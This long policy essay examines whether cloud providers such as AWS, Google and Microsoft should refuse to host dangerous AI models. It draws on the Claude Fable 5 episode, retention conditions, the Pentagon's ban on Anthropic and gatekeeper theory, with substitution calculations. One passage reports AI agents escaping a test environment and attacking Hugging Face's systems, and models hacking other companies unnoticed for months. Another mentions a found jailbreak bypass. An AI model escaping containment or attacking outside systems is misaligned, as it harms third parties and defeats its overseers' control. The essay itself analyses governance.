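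That is better than arguing by telephone over whether a jailbreak is "narrow". But a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in a low score. The draft would be more useful to a host if the host or an independent laboratory could also run the comparison.

### What kind of act this was

Amazon tested Fable 5, told Anthropic what it had found and, by most accounts, told the government, but none of this was a refusal to host the model. AWS sold Fable 5 from 9 June, and neither the companies' statements nor that week's press accounts mention AWS withdrawing it, restricting it or threatening to do so before the directive. AWS operates Bedrock, so it presumably removed the model from there on 12 June, but it was acting on Anthropic's decision, which the government had forced.

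Hosting also seems to have contributed little to what Amazon knew. Its researchers found the bypass by sending prompts, as any customer could. Moussouris writes that they also tried Mythos, but Amazon had access to Mythos through Glasswing. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they used the weights on AWS's machines or the logs of other customers' requests. An independent security company with the same skills could have found the bypass, but its chief executive would have been less likely to speak to the White House that week, and officials might not have believed the company so quickly.

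The warning had a much larger effect than a refusal would have. If AWS had dropped Fable 5 from Bedrock, customers could still have used it through Anthropic, Google Cloud or Microsoft. Instead, everyone lost the model for more than two weeks. Amazon could have decided the extent of a refusal itself, but the warning left the response to officials who had their own quarrel with Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. His motives are also hard to read, since Amazon is both one of Anthropic's largest investors and its competitor.

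When the model returned, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that AWS considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to its customers when it releases models. In the same statement, she praised Mantle's protection of weights. She wanted defenders to have Mythos-class models, but without giving attackers new abilities before companies, governments and universities had a chance to protect themselves. She thought the safeguards' most important job was to keep attackers from using the models for deep research into software flaws.

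This is a broader duty than shared responsibility, because it covers people who have no contract with AWS but whom a hosted model might harm. Heim and colleagues had proposed that governments give providers such a role, while Herzog presented it as something AWS already considers.

She was less specific about how AWS acts on it. She wrote that AWS's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, and that AWS believed the latest version gave attackers no significant new abilities. She didn't mention Jassy's reported calls or the directive, and she didn't say whether AWS would have kept Fable 5 off Bedrock if its red team had found the new safeguards too weak.

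## Other cases of refusal, conditional hosting and continued hosting

When Claude Fable 5 returned to Bedrock in July 2026, customers could use it only under conditions that don't apply to most models in the catalogue. Anthropic set the conditions, and AWS enforces them. In other cases, cloud companies kept a model available under political pressure, or cut off a customer for breaking their terms. The cases differ in what the provider refused or kept hosting, its reasons, its evidence, and the effect of its decision.

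### The conditions on Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic classes Fable 5 as a "Covered Model". Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines this as a Claude model whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are substantially greater than those of earlier models and raise the risk from misuse. The list began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November it also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. The rules apply on every cloud that offers the model. When Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September, AWS (2026) also attributed the designation to Anthropic.

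The main rule requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days, which helps to detect misuse that no single exchange reveals. For example, an attacker might use one account to map a company's network and another to write a program that tries passwords. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it would not link the two.

That reasoning is sound, but there is little public evidence for it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including cyberattacks and the theft of business customers' login details. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often stored records reveal something that the immediate filters miss.

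Bedrock enforces the rule through a setting that AWS describes in its documentation. The customer chooses how much record keeping to accept, on a scale with four steps:

1. AWS keeps nothing.
2. AWS follows the model's own default.
3. AWS keeps the traffic, and its staff may review it.
4. AWS may also share the traffic with the developer.

Each model has a minimum step, and Bedrock blocks any request whose setting is below it. Bedrock uses the setting on the customer's project if there is one, then the setting on the customer's account in that region, and otherwise the model's default. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 require step 3. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts step 1, so a customer that allows review for Fable 5 doesn't expose its Opus 4.8 work to review.

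InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable 5 required step 4 at launch. The step remains as a legacy setting, but according to the European edition of AWS's documentation, choosing it no longer sends anything to the developer. AWS now stores and checks the traffic itself.

This has given AWS information that it had previously promised not to collect. In April 2026, AWS's *Abuse detection* described a fully automated process in which no person saw customers' prompts or the model's answers. A few months later, AWS was reviewing traffic for some of the most capable models it sells. It may ask customers to explain suspicious use and suspend those who break the rules or don't reply. A host that wants to refuse dangerous uses needs this kind of information, but AWS began collecting it because Anthropic required it.

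The model's safeguards affect ordinary customers too. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's classifiers block cybersecurity and biology requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and refusals are considerably more common than with earlier Claude models. AWS advises customers to assume refusals will be routine when they write their software.

### How customers responded

The retention rule kept out many customers whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the original rule a deal breaker. In the United States, hospitals need a contract with each company that handles patients' records for them. Those using Bedrock had one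 with AWS but not necessarily with Anthropic.

Chris Farris of Securosis, which had objected to the broken promise about prompts, also worried that sharing data with Anthropic would expose European companies' data to US legal demands. That concern is weaker than the others, since AWS is an American company too. His criticism of how AWS introduced the change is stronger. AWS released the setting with the models, without notifying customers' security teams, and a company that wanted to stop its staff from turning it on had to find the instructions deep in the documentation.

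Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers and with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. Any warnings go to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team must handle the warnings itself.

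Warning the customer works well when the customer is the victim, since a bank whose account is being used by a thief has every reason to act. The warning is less effective when the customer is misusing the model, because it goes to the culprit. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, which presumably excludes most such customers, and its immediate filters and usage rules still apply.

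A more obvious gap is that eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention during the transition to the safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December. Anthropic gave theft of business customers' login details as a reason for keeping records, yet the exemption covers business customers. It may be a reasonable concession to banks that already monitor their own systems closely, but it suggests that the condition was negotiable once enough large customers objected.

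CX Today's headline overstates the change by saying that Anthropic dropped the requirement. Customers outside the programme are still subject to the 30-day rule, and those inside it will eventually have to keep records too, though they can store the records themselves. AWS (2026) applied the Covered Model terms even when it brought Fable 5.1 to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work.

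### Microsoft restricts its own employees

Microsoft reportedly objected to the same rule in June 2026, but as a user of the model. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relays a report that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention policy. PYMNTS took the story from Reuters, which took it from The Verge, so coverage by all three adds little to its reliability.

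The restriction was narrow. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that it applied to the model menu in the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Employees could still choose other Claude models, which kept no records. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Microsoft worried that staff would share confidential information with Fable 5.

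Microsoft therefore had a reason to keep its secrets away from Fable 5, but it didn't claim that the model was dangerous, and it didn't need to test the model's abilities before deciding. The restriction didn't stop customers from using Fable 5 through Microsoft Foundry. It also had little time to have any effect, because the reports appeared on 10 June and the model went offline for everyone two days later.

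A company can sell a product that its own lawyers won't let employees use, because each customer decides what data to risk. Headlines about Microsoft "restricting" Fable 5 could therefore easily be misread as reports of a host refusing a model.

### What customers may do with a hosted model

Providers also limit use through their terms of service. On Bedrock, customers have to follow both AWS's acceptable-use policy and the model developer's. In advice to public-sector customers, AWS lists areas where developers' rules differ, including law enforcement, surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing (using data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them). Developers can grant exceptions to some bans but not to others.

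A police force could therefore be barred from using one model in the catalogue for its project but allowed to use another, even though AWS runs both on the same kind of machine. AWS advises customers to check the rules before they spend engineering time on a model they may not be allowed to use.

Monitoring also differs by developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. This retention rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight models. Whichever model a customer chooses, AWS checks for images of child sexual abuse, may block the request, and may report it to the authorities.

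AWS thus refuses many uses under rules it didn't write. A developer that wants to forbid a use only has to persuade AWS to enforce the developer's policy, even if AWS disagrees with it. If a developer's rules are permissive, AWS's own policy is the only other contractual limit, and little public information exists about how often AWS suspends anyone under it.

### Keeping Claude after the Pentagon's ban

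In early 2026 the US government pressured cloud companies to drop Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down in late February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

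Hegseth wrote on social media that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so his post, taken literally, would have required them to stop hosting Claude for anyone.

The formal notice was narrower. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports Anthropic's reading that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The clouds relied on much the same reading:

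- Microsoft gave the fullest explanation. As Gold reports in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*, a spokesperson said that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to every customer except the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.
- Google told CNBC that the decision did not stop it from working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, and that Claude remained available on Google Cloud, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft To Continue Work With Blacklisted Anthropic On Non-Defense Projects*.
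- Amazon took a similar position. Lamba (2026), in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*, reports that AWS was helping customers move Department of War work from Claude to other models on its cloud, while everyone else could continue to use it.

These assurances were modest. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* notes that they came from spokespeople answering reporters, and that none of the three companies had issued a public statement. The spokespeople said the law allowed the companies to continue offering Claude, but did not defend Anthropic's limits on military use. Continuing also suited the companies commercially, since all three earn money from selling Claude and Microsoft had promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

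AWS also lost very little by complying with the Pentagon. Its military customers moved to other models in its catalogue, and it could still sell Claude to other customers.

The courts have since disagreed about the ban, which rested on two laws. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that Anthropic had challenged the decision by mid-November.

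The appeals court held that a supplier's restrictions on how the government uses a model can amount to a supply-chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. National Law Review observes that the same power might now apply to other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A cloud company that refused to run a model for a military purpose would have to consider whether it could be labeled a supply-chain risk too, and it probably has far more government business to lose than Anthropic had.

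### A test before listing

Microsoft has also said it vets models before offering them. In January 2025 it added R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to its Azure catalogue nine days after the model's release. It said R1 had undergone red teaming, automated tests of its behaviour and security reviews. The announcement did not give the results or any criteria for passing, so it does not show what would have led Microsoft to reject the model.

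That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee that employees could not use DeepSeek's own app, out of concern that their data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda might influence the answers. The ban is partly consistent with Microsoft's hosting of R1, because prompts to a model on Microsoft's own machines don't have to go to DeepSeek. The risk of propaganda lies partly in the weights. Smith said that Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful effects, but he didn't explain how.

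A host can therefore change an open-weight model's weights and list the modified version, as well as accept or reject the original. It normally couldn't do this with a closed model such as Claude without the developer's agreement.

### Cutting off customers

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The previous month, the Guardian and its partners had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in a public message that a review had found evidence to support parts of the reporting.

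Smith said that the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not read the customer's data. The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. They could support the newspaper's account, but Microsoft probably would not have recognised mass surveillance from them alone. It had sold the services for years, and acted after journalists reported what they were used for. The effect was also limited, since Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

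Two older decisions by Amazon concerned websites, where the evidence was public. In December 2010, AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about the site, but AWS denied acting on a government inquiry. It said WikiLeaks didn't own the rights to the documents and that publishing them could endanger people. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of such posts. A federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month.

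The model hub Hugging Face came closer to refusing a model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, trained a language model on posts from an extremist section of the 4chan message board and uploaded the weights. He also let the model post on the board through automated accounts. Hugging Face disabled downloads because of the harm the model could do. Anyone could see the training data and try the model, so the hub didn't need privileged access to judge it. People who had already downloaded the weights kept their copies.

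### Models, customers and uses

When the cases are sorted by target and by where the decision originated, few involve a cloud company publicly rejecting a model as too dangerous.

| Case | Main target | Who made the judgement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and later versions on Bedrock | A model, through conditions | Anthropic | Its own account of attempted misuse |
| Microsoft's staff and Fable 5 | Employees' use | Microsoft, as a user | The retention policy |
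| Claude after the Pentagon's ban | Military use | The Pentagon, with the clouds deciding how far to comply | Lawyers' reading of the order |
| DeepSeek's R1 on Azure | A model, which Microsoft accepted | Microsoft | Unpublished tests |
| Israeli defence ministry | A customer's use | Microsoft | Press reports, then business records |
| WikiLeaks and Parler | Customers | Amazon | Public content |
| The 4chan model | A model | Hugging Face | Public tests and training data |

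Cloud companies acted most decisively against customers and uses. They could point to terms of service that already banned the conduct, and journalists or the public had usually noticed the problem first. To reject a model, a host would have to predict what people might do with it, often before anyone had done it. In the one clear removal of a model, Hugging Face had no hosting contract to lose because an individual had uploaded the model for free.

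In most of these cases, the provider's decision was consistent with its commercial interest. Amazon dropped WikiLeaks and Parler, but both were worth far less to it than Anthropic is now. Microsoft ended some services for the Israeli ministry but kept the rest of the relationship. When the Pentagon's order threatened a product that earns the cloud providers a great deal of money, all three interpreted the order in a way that let them keep selling it. That interpretation may well have been correct, but it doesn't show how they would act if safety required them to give up that income.

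The public record probably also misses some refusals. If AWS or Google tested a model and declined to list it, neither the provider nor the developer would have much reason to announce it. Outsiders would see only that the model was missing from the catalogue, which could also be because of price, lack of demand or another ordinary reason. A provider that wanted credit for its judgement could publish the tests it runs before listing, the results that would lead it to reject a model, and the number of models it has rejected.

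## Whether refusal reduces the risk

As far as outsiders can tell, cloud companies have hardly ever turned away a model because they thought it was too dangerous. The argument that they should do so more often has five premises:

1. Some AI models endanger people who neither made them nor chose to use them.
2. Developers and regulators will not always stop such models in time.
3. Training these models, or running them for large numbers of people, takes a great deal of computing power.
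4. Few companies can supply that much.
5. Those companies can tell which models to refuse.

The argument that a provider prevents harm by refusing a dangerous model needs a sixth premise, that the refused developer or its users can't get the same thing elsewhere. Without it, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a developer that Amazon turns away may be able to go to Google.

Events in July 2026 support the first two premises. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training only after the attack. The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic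 had hacked other companies' systems, and that this went unnoticed for months at a time.

Declining to list a model would not have prevented the July attack, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. To prevent it, a host would have had to know beforehand that the test was unsafe and deny OpenAI the machines.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Lawyers and accountants can sometimes stop a client's fraud by refusing to work on it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise people in this position for failing to withhold their help. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper. In plainer words, they are:

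- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The first condition holds for the worst harms. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that controls in advance may be justified when the damage would be too great for anyone to compensate. The threat of a lawsuit deters a developer too little if it could never pay for the catastrophe it might cause. For smaller harms, such as fraud by a customer whom the police can identify, ordinary penalties may be enough.

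The second condition holds too. Providers earn money from the models they host, and several own stakes in the developers. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. His argument works for harm to the buyer but is much weaker when a model helps its buyer harm someone else.

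Kraakman was writing about legal duties. Weak private incentives are a reason to impose such duties, but also a reason to doubt that providers will voluntarily refuse profitable models.

Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the service. A provider can check a customer's identity cheaply, but testing a model for danger is expensive. Zittrain notes that a company that already edits the content it carries may be able to act as a gatekeeper at little extra cost. AWS is in roughly that position with Bedrock, but not when it rents out bare infrastructure.

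Kraakman also distinguished three roles for gatekeepers. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. By most accounts, Amazon acted as a whistleblower over Claude Fable 5. A provider can act as a bouncer by refusing customers on a sanctions list, but whether a model is dangerous is seldom simple to determine. Judging that is a chaperone's role, which suits a provider running a managed model service better than one renting out machines.

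The third condition is that a provider can stop the harm even when the developer would rather get its compute elsewhere. Its ability to do so depends on how many other sources of compute there are.

### How concentrated large-scale computing is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data don't cover every owner, but the market is concentrated. In 2023 the newsletter Interconnected compared the handful of cloud providers that mattered for AI with more than 4,000 American banks, and concluded that rules for the cloud providers would be practical to enforce.

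Concentration means that a regulator would have few companies to deal with, but most capacity would remain if any one of them refused a developer. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If it turned a developer away, other companies would still own about three quarters of the capacity.

Even the capacity outside the big five is large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the five still owned 71% of it, other companies had the equivalent of about 5.8 million. That is more than three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, though it is spread among many owners, some in China.

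An outside provider also has no hold over a developer that owns its machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes who supplies it:

| Developer | Chips in use (H100 equivalents) | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
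| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX, its parent company |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on outside hosts. They account for about 48% of the capacity in the table, so more than half belongs to developers that no outside provider could easily refuse. The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning more of their machines.

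A developer that loses its host has to find other machines, though, and few are available in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than capacity. A refusal by a large host could therefore delay a developer for months, at least until suppliers catch up. The shortage also makes refusal cheaper for the host, which can rent the machines to someone else.

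The third premise, that dangerous models need a lot of computing power, is true of only some dangerous models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. 100 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, could do that in 29 days. Many companies that have never dealt with a hyperscaler could train a similarly small model with a dangerous speciality. Better algorithms also keep lowering the computing power needed for any given ability, so many more hosts will later be able to train a model that only a few could train today.

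Running a finished model takes even less computing power. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters can fit on one H200 chip. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight such chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour, renting all eight costs $384 a day. A group of ten criminals wouldn't need the enormous data centres that a provider needs to serve millions of users.

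### A simple calculation

The chance of finding a substitute can be combined with the chance of noticing the danger in one formula:

share of harm prevented = chance of detection × chance that no substitute is found

If a provider recognises 80% of the models it ought to refuse, and 30% of the customers it refuses find no substitute, refusal prevents 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24% of the harm. Recognising all such models would raise this only to 30%, whereas doubling the share of refused customers who find no substitute would raise it to 48%. When substitutes are easy to find, better detection alone therefore prevents little additional harm.

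The formula assumes that the provider refuses every dangerous model it recognises. If it refuses only half of them because it wants the income from the rest, the 24% falls to 12%.

Nobody has measured these chances for AI models. The figures below are illustrations, chosen to fit what is known about each kind of refusal.

| What the provider refuses | Chance of detection | Chance of no substitute | Share of harm prevented |
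|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier training run by a developer that rents its machines | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% |
| A closed model that two other clouds also sell | 0.8 | 0.09 | 7% |
| A model that anyone can download | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

**A frontier training run.** A provider can hardly overlook a customer that wants 20,000 chips for two months, but it can't test a model that hasn't been trained yet. It has to judge the danger from the developer's plans and record, so detection is estimated at 0.5. A developer that is refused has few substitutes, because few hosts have that many free chips in one place. If a government told the provider which runs were dangerous, detection might rise to 0.9 and the share prevented to 54%. The share would be zero if the developer owned its data centres, because it wouldn't need a provider.

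Developers may also find unexpected substitutes. Interconnected reported in 2023 that Chinese companies barred from buying certain Nvidia chips had rented them from cloud providers, and that blacklisted organisations used subsidiaries and shell companies to hide their identities. A provider that refuses a developer by name may unknowingly rent machines to the same people under another name.

When a closed model runs on three clouds, each provider knows which model it is running and can test it, so risks are easier to detect. But if one provider refuses the model and the other two would each independently refuse it with a probability of 0.3, the chance that both do is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Even that overstates the chance of blocking access if the developer also sells the model directly, as Anthropic does. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2016) describes a similar weakness in large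 business deals, where dividing oversight among several gatekeepers leaves gaps.

Customers may also settle for a different model. When Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use, OpenAI moved quickly to strengthen its own partnership with the Pentagon, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Anthropic refused as a developer rather than a host, but a customer that a host turns away can also switch to another model.

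**A downloadable model.** A provider will seldom notice an altered open-weight model, and a customer it refuses can rent a machine elsewhere or buy one. Zittrain describes a close parallel in file sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed software for exchanging files. The ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software, because newer file-sharing systems often had no central service to shut down.

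The fifth premise also looks different across these three cases. A provider can best judge a closed model in its own catalogue, but one provider's refusal does little good there because other clouds sell the model too. It is less able to judge a training run, where a refusal could do much more.

### The value of delay

The formula treats a substitute found after six months the same as one found immediately. But a refusal that only delays a dangerous model can still be useful if somebody uses the extra time.

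Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws, and the damage attackers could do with it each month halves every four months as companies repair their systems. If a refusal delays the attackers by four months and repairs continue at the same pace, the total damage also halves. If companies don't start repairs until the attacks begin, the same damage happens four months later.

The formula can include this:

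share of harm prevented = detection × (no substitute + late substitute × share of harm avoided by the delay)

With the original figures, 30% of those refused find no substitute and 70% find one after a delay. If the delay prevents half the harm from that 70%, refusal prevents 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 52% of the harm instead of 24%.

If every host refused to run one of the most capable closed models, that could realistically delay access to its capabilities by about four months, assuming nobody offers an equally good closed model and open-weight models keep following at their recent distance. *The Epoch Brief* reports that open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. That gap is for models in general, so it could be shorter or longer for a particular skill such as hacking.

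Whether a four-month delay is long enough depends on the danger. Companies can fix many software flaws in that time, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease would probably take longer. Refusal causes no useful delay if the customer can open an account with another cloud provider the same day.

### When the refused model would have helped defenders

Kraakman also considered the harm gatekeeping does to innocent third parties. With AI models, refusal most clearly harms people who would have used the model for protection. A host that had refused to run Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, for example, would have kept it from the defenders in Project Glasswing as well as from attackers.

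Defenders may even lose more than attackers do. A hospital may need a new contract before it can send patients' records to another company, while a criminal may need only a stolen password. Suppose attackers would do 100 units of damage with a model, and defenders would use it to prevent 50. With the original figures, refusal prevents 24 units of the attackers' damage. If 70% of the defenders can't switch to another source, refusal also removes 0.8 × 0.7 × 50 = 28 units of protection, so it does slightly more harm than good.

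This is a strong argument against refusing such a model altogether, but a weaker one against restricting it. A provider can offer the model only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Somebody has to choose those customers, though, and small organisations with nobody to vouch for them are likely to be left out. The argument is also weaker when a model's dangerous ability has little defensive use, such as designing a new pathogen, because access to the model doesn't by itself protect people from the pathogen.

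### Can providers close the gaps together?

If substitution is the main weakness of refusal, the natural answer is for providers to act together. Amazon made a similar point about AI development in September 2026, saying that models should be released when they are ready and safe, and that there are risks if this "doesn't happen collectively". The Straits Times notes that Amazon did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would match the measures other companies had promised.

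Providers could use the same tests without agreeing to refuse anything. If three providers test a model separately, and each recognises the danger 80% of the time, all three recognise it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they share one set of results and judge it the same way, they all recognise the danger 80% of the time.

But if providers share test results, any mistake affects all of them. Suppose three clouds each run their own test, each test wrongly fails 5% of harmless models, and the errors are independent. All three would then reject one harmless model in 8,000. With a single shared test that has the same error rate, all three would reject one in 20, and the developer would have no other large cloud to turn to. A shared test would therefore need to be more accurate than one provider's own test, and the developer would need a way to challenge the result.

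#### Competition law

The objection to cooperation is that competing companies are not allowed to jointly restrict what they sell. So far the public debate has been about developers, several of which called for slower development in September 2026. Holland & Knight warns that US law could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement among competitors to reduce output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. AI Central adds that the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It had not replaced them by July 2026.

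Antitrust officials have been less concerned about cooperation on safety than about new exemptions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

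A 2014 policy statement from the same two agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's article, the statement covers technical details such as the signs of an attack, and doesn't necessarily cover agreements about when to release a product. By analogy, providers would probably face fairly low antitrust risk if they told each other about a jailbreak. They would face much more risk if they agreed to drop a model, particularly one that competes with their own.

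Shared tests fall between the two. Mondaq's article advises companies to keep any collaboration narrow and make their own decisions. Under that advice, three cloud providers could still read the same report and each decide what to do. They would be less certain that the others would refuse too, but would keep much of the benefit.

Providers could also use a common standard as an excuse to do no more than it requires. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Providers could likewise agree on a weak test and stop looking for dangers it doesn't cover. Scrutiny of their cooperation under competition law would then be welcome, since it can protect safety as well as customers' choice.

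#### International rules

Governments could remove the legal doubt by requiring every large provider to apply the same rules. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. But the five largest owners are all American, so US rules alone could cover companies with most of the world's capacity, including some of their data centres abroad.

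The remaining capacity is harder to cover with international rules. Most chips that belong to Chinese companies are probably in China, and Epoch AI's estimates leave out smuggled chips. Heim and colleagues also warn that American oversight could make US providers less attractive to foreign governments, which might then buy elsewhere. Rules for large providers would also do little about a model that someone runs on eight chips of their own. International rules would therefore help most with frontier training runs, where refusal already works best.

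#### Refusal as a signal

One provider's refusal can also influence the others without any agreement. If AWS publicly declined a model and explained why, Google and Microsoft would have a reason to test it again, and their customers would ask about it. If this raised each company's chance of refusing from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that both refuse would rise from 0.09 to 0.36, and the share of harm prevented would rise from 7% to 29%.

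A refusal works as a signal to others only if it is public and the reasons for it are convincing. Providers have little incentive to publicise a refusal, and attackers could learn from a detailed explanation which model to look for. Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 was not such a signal because it went privately to officials.

### Moving the problem to less careful hosts

A refused developer may move to a host that has worse security, keeps no records and asks no questions. The weights would then be easier to steal, and customers' misuse of the model might go unnoticed. In the original formula, such a move does not change how dangerous the model is.

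If 70% of those refused find another host, refusal stops reducing total harm once the move makes their models about 43% more dangerous (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). Above that, the extra harm from those who moved outweighs the harm prevented by stopping the other 30%. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a careless host makes a model. The increase may be small for an open-weight model, which has no secret weights to steal. It could be large for a leading closed model whose weights move from a host at SL3 to one at SL1.

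Large developers are the least likely to make such a move, because few careless hosts have enough machines for them. But stricter rules could strengthen the largest providers at the expense of smaller ones, as Interconnected warned. Heim and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, because their rules would apply only to hosts and customers with very large AI workloads.

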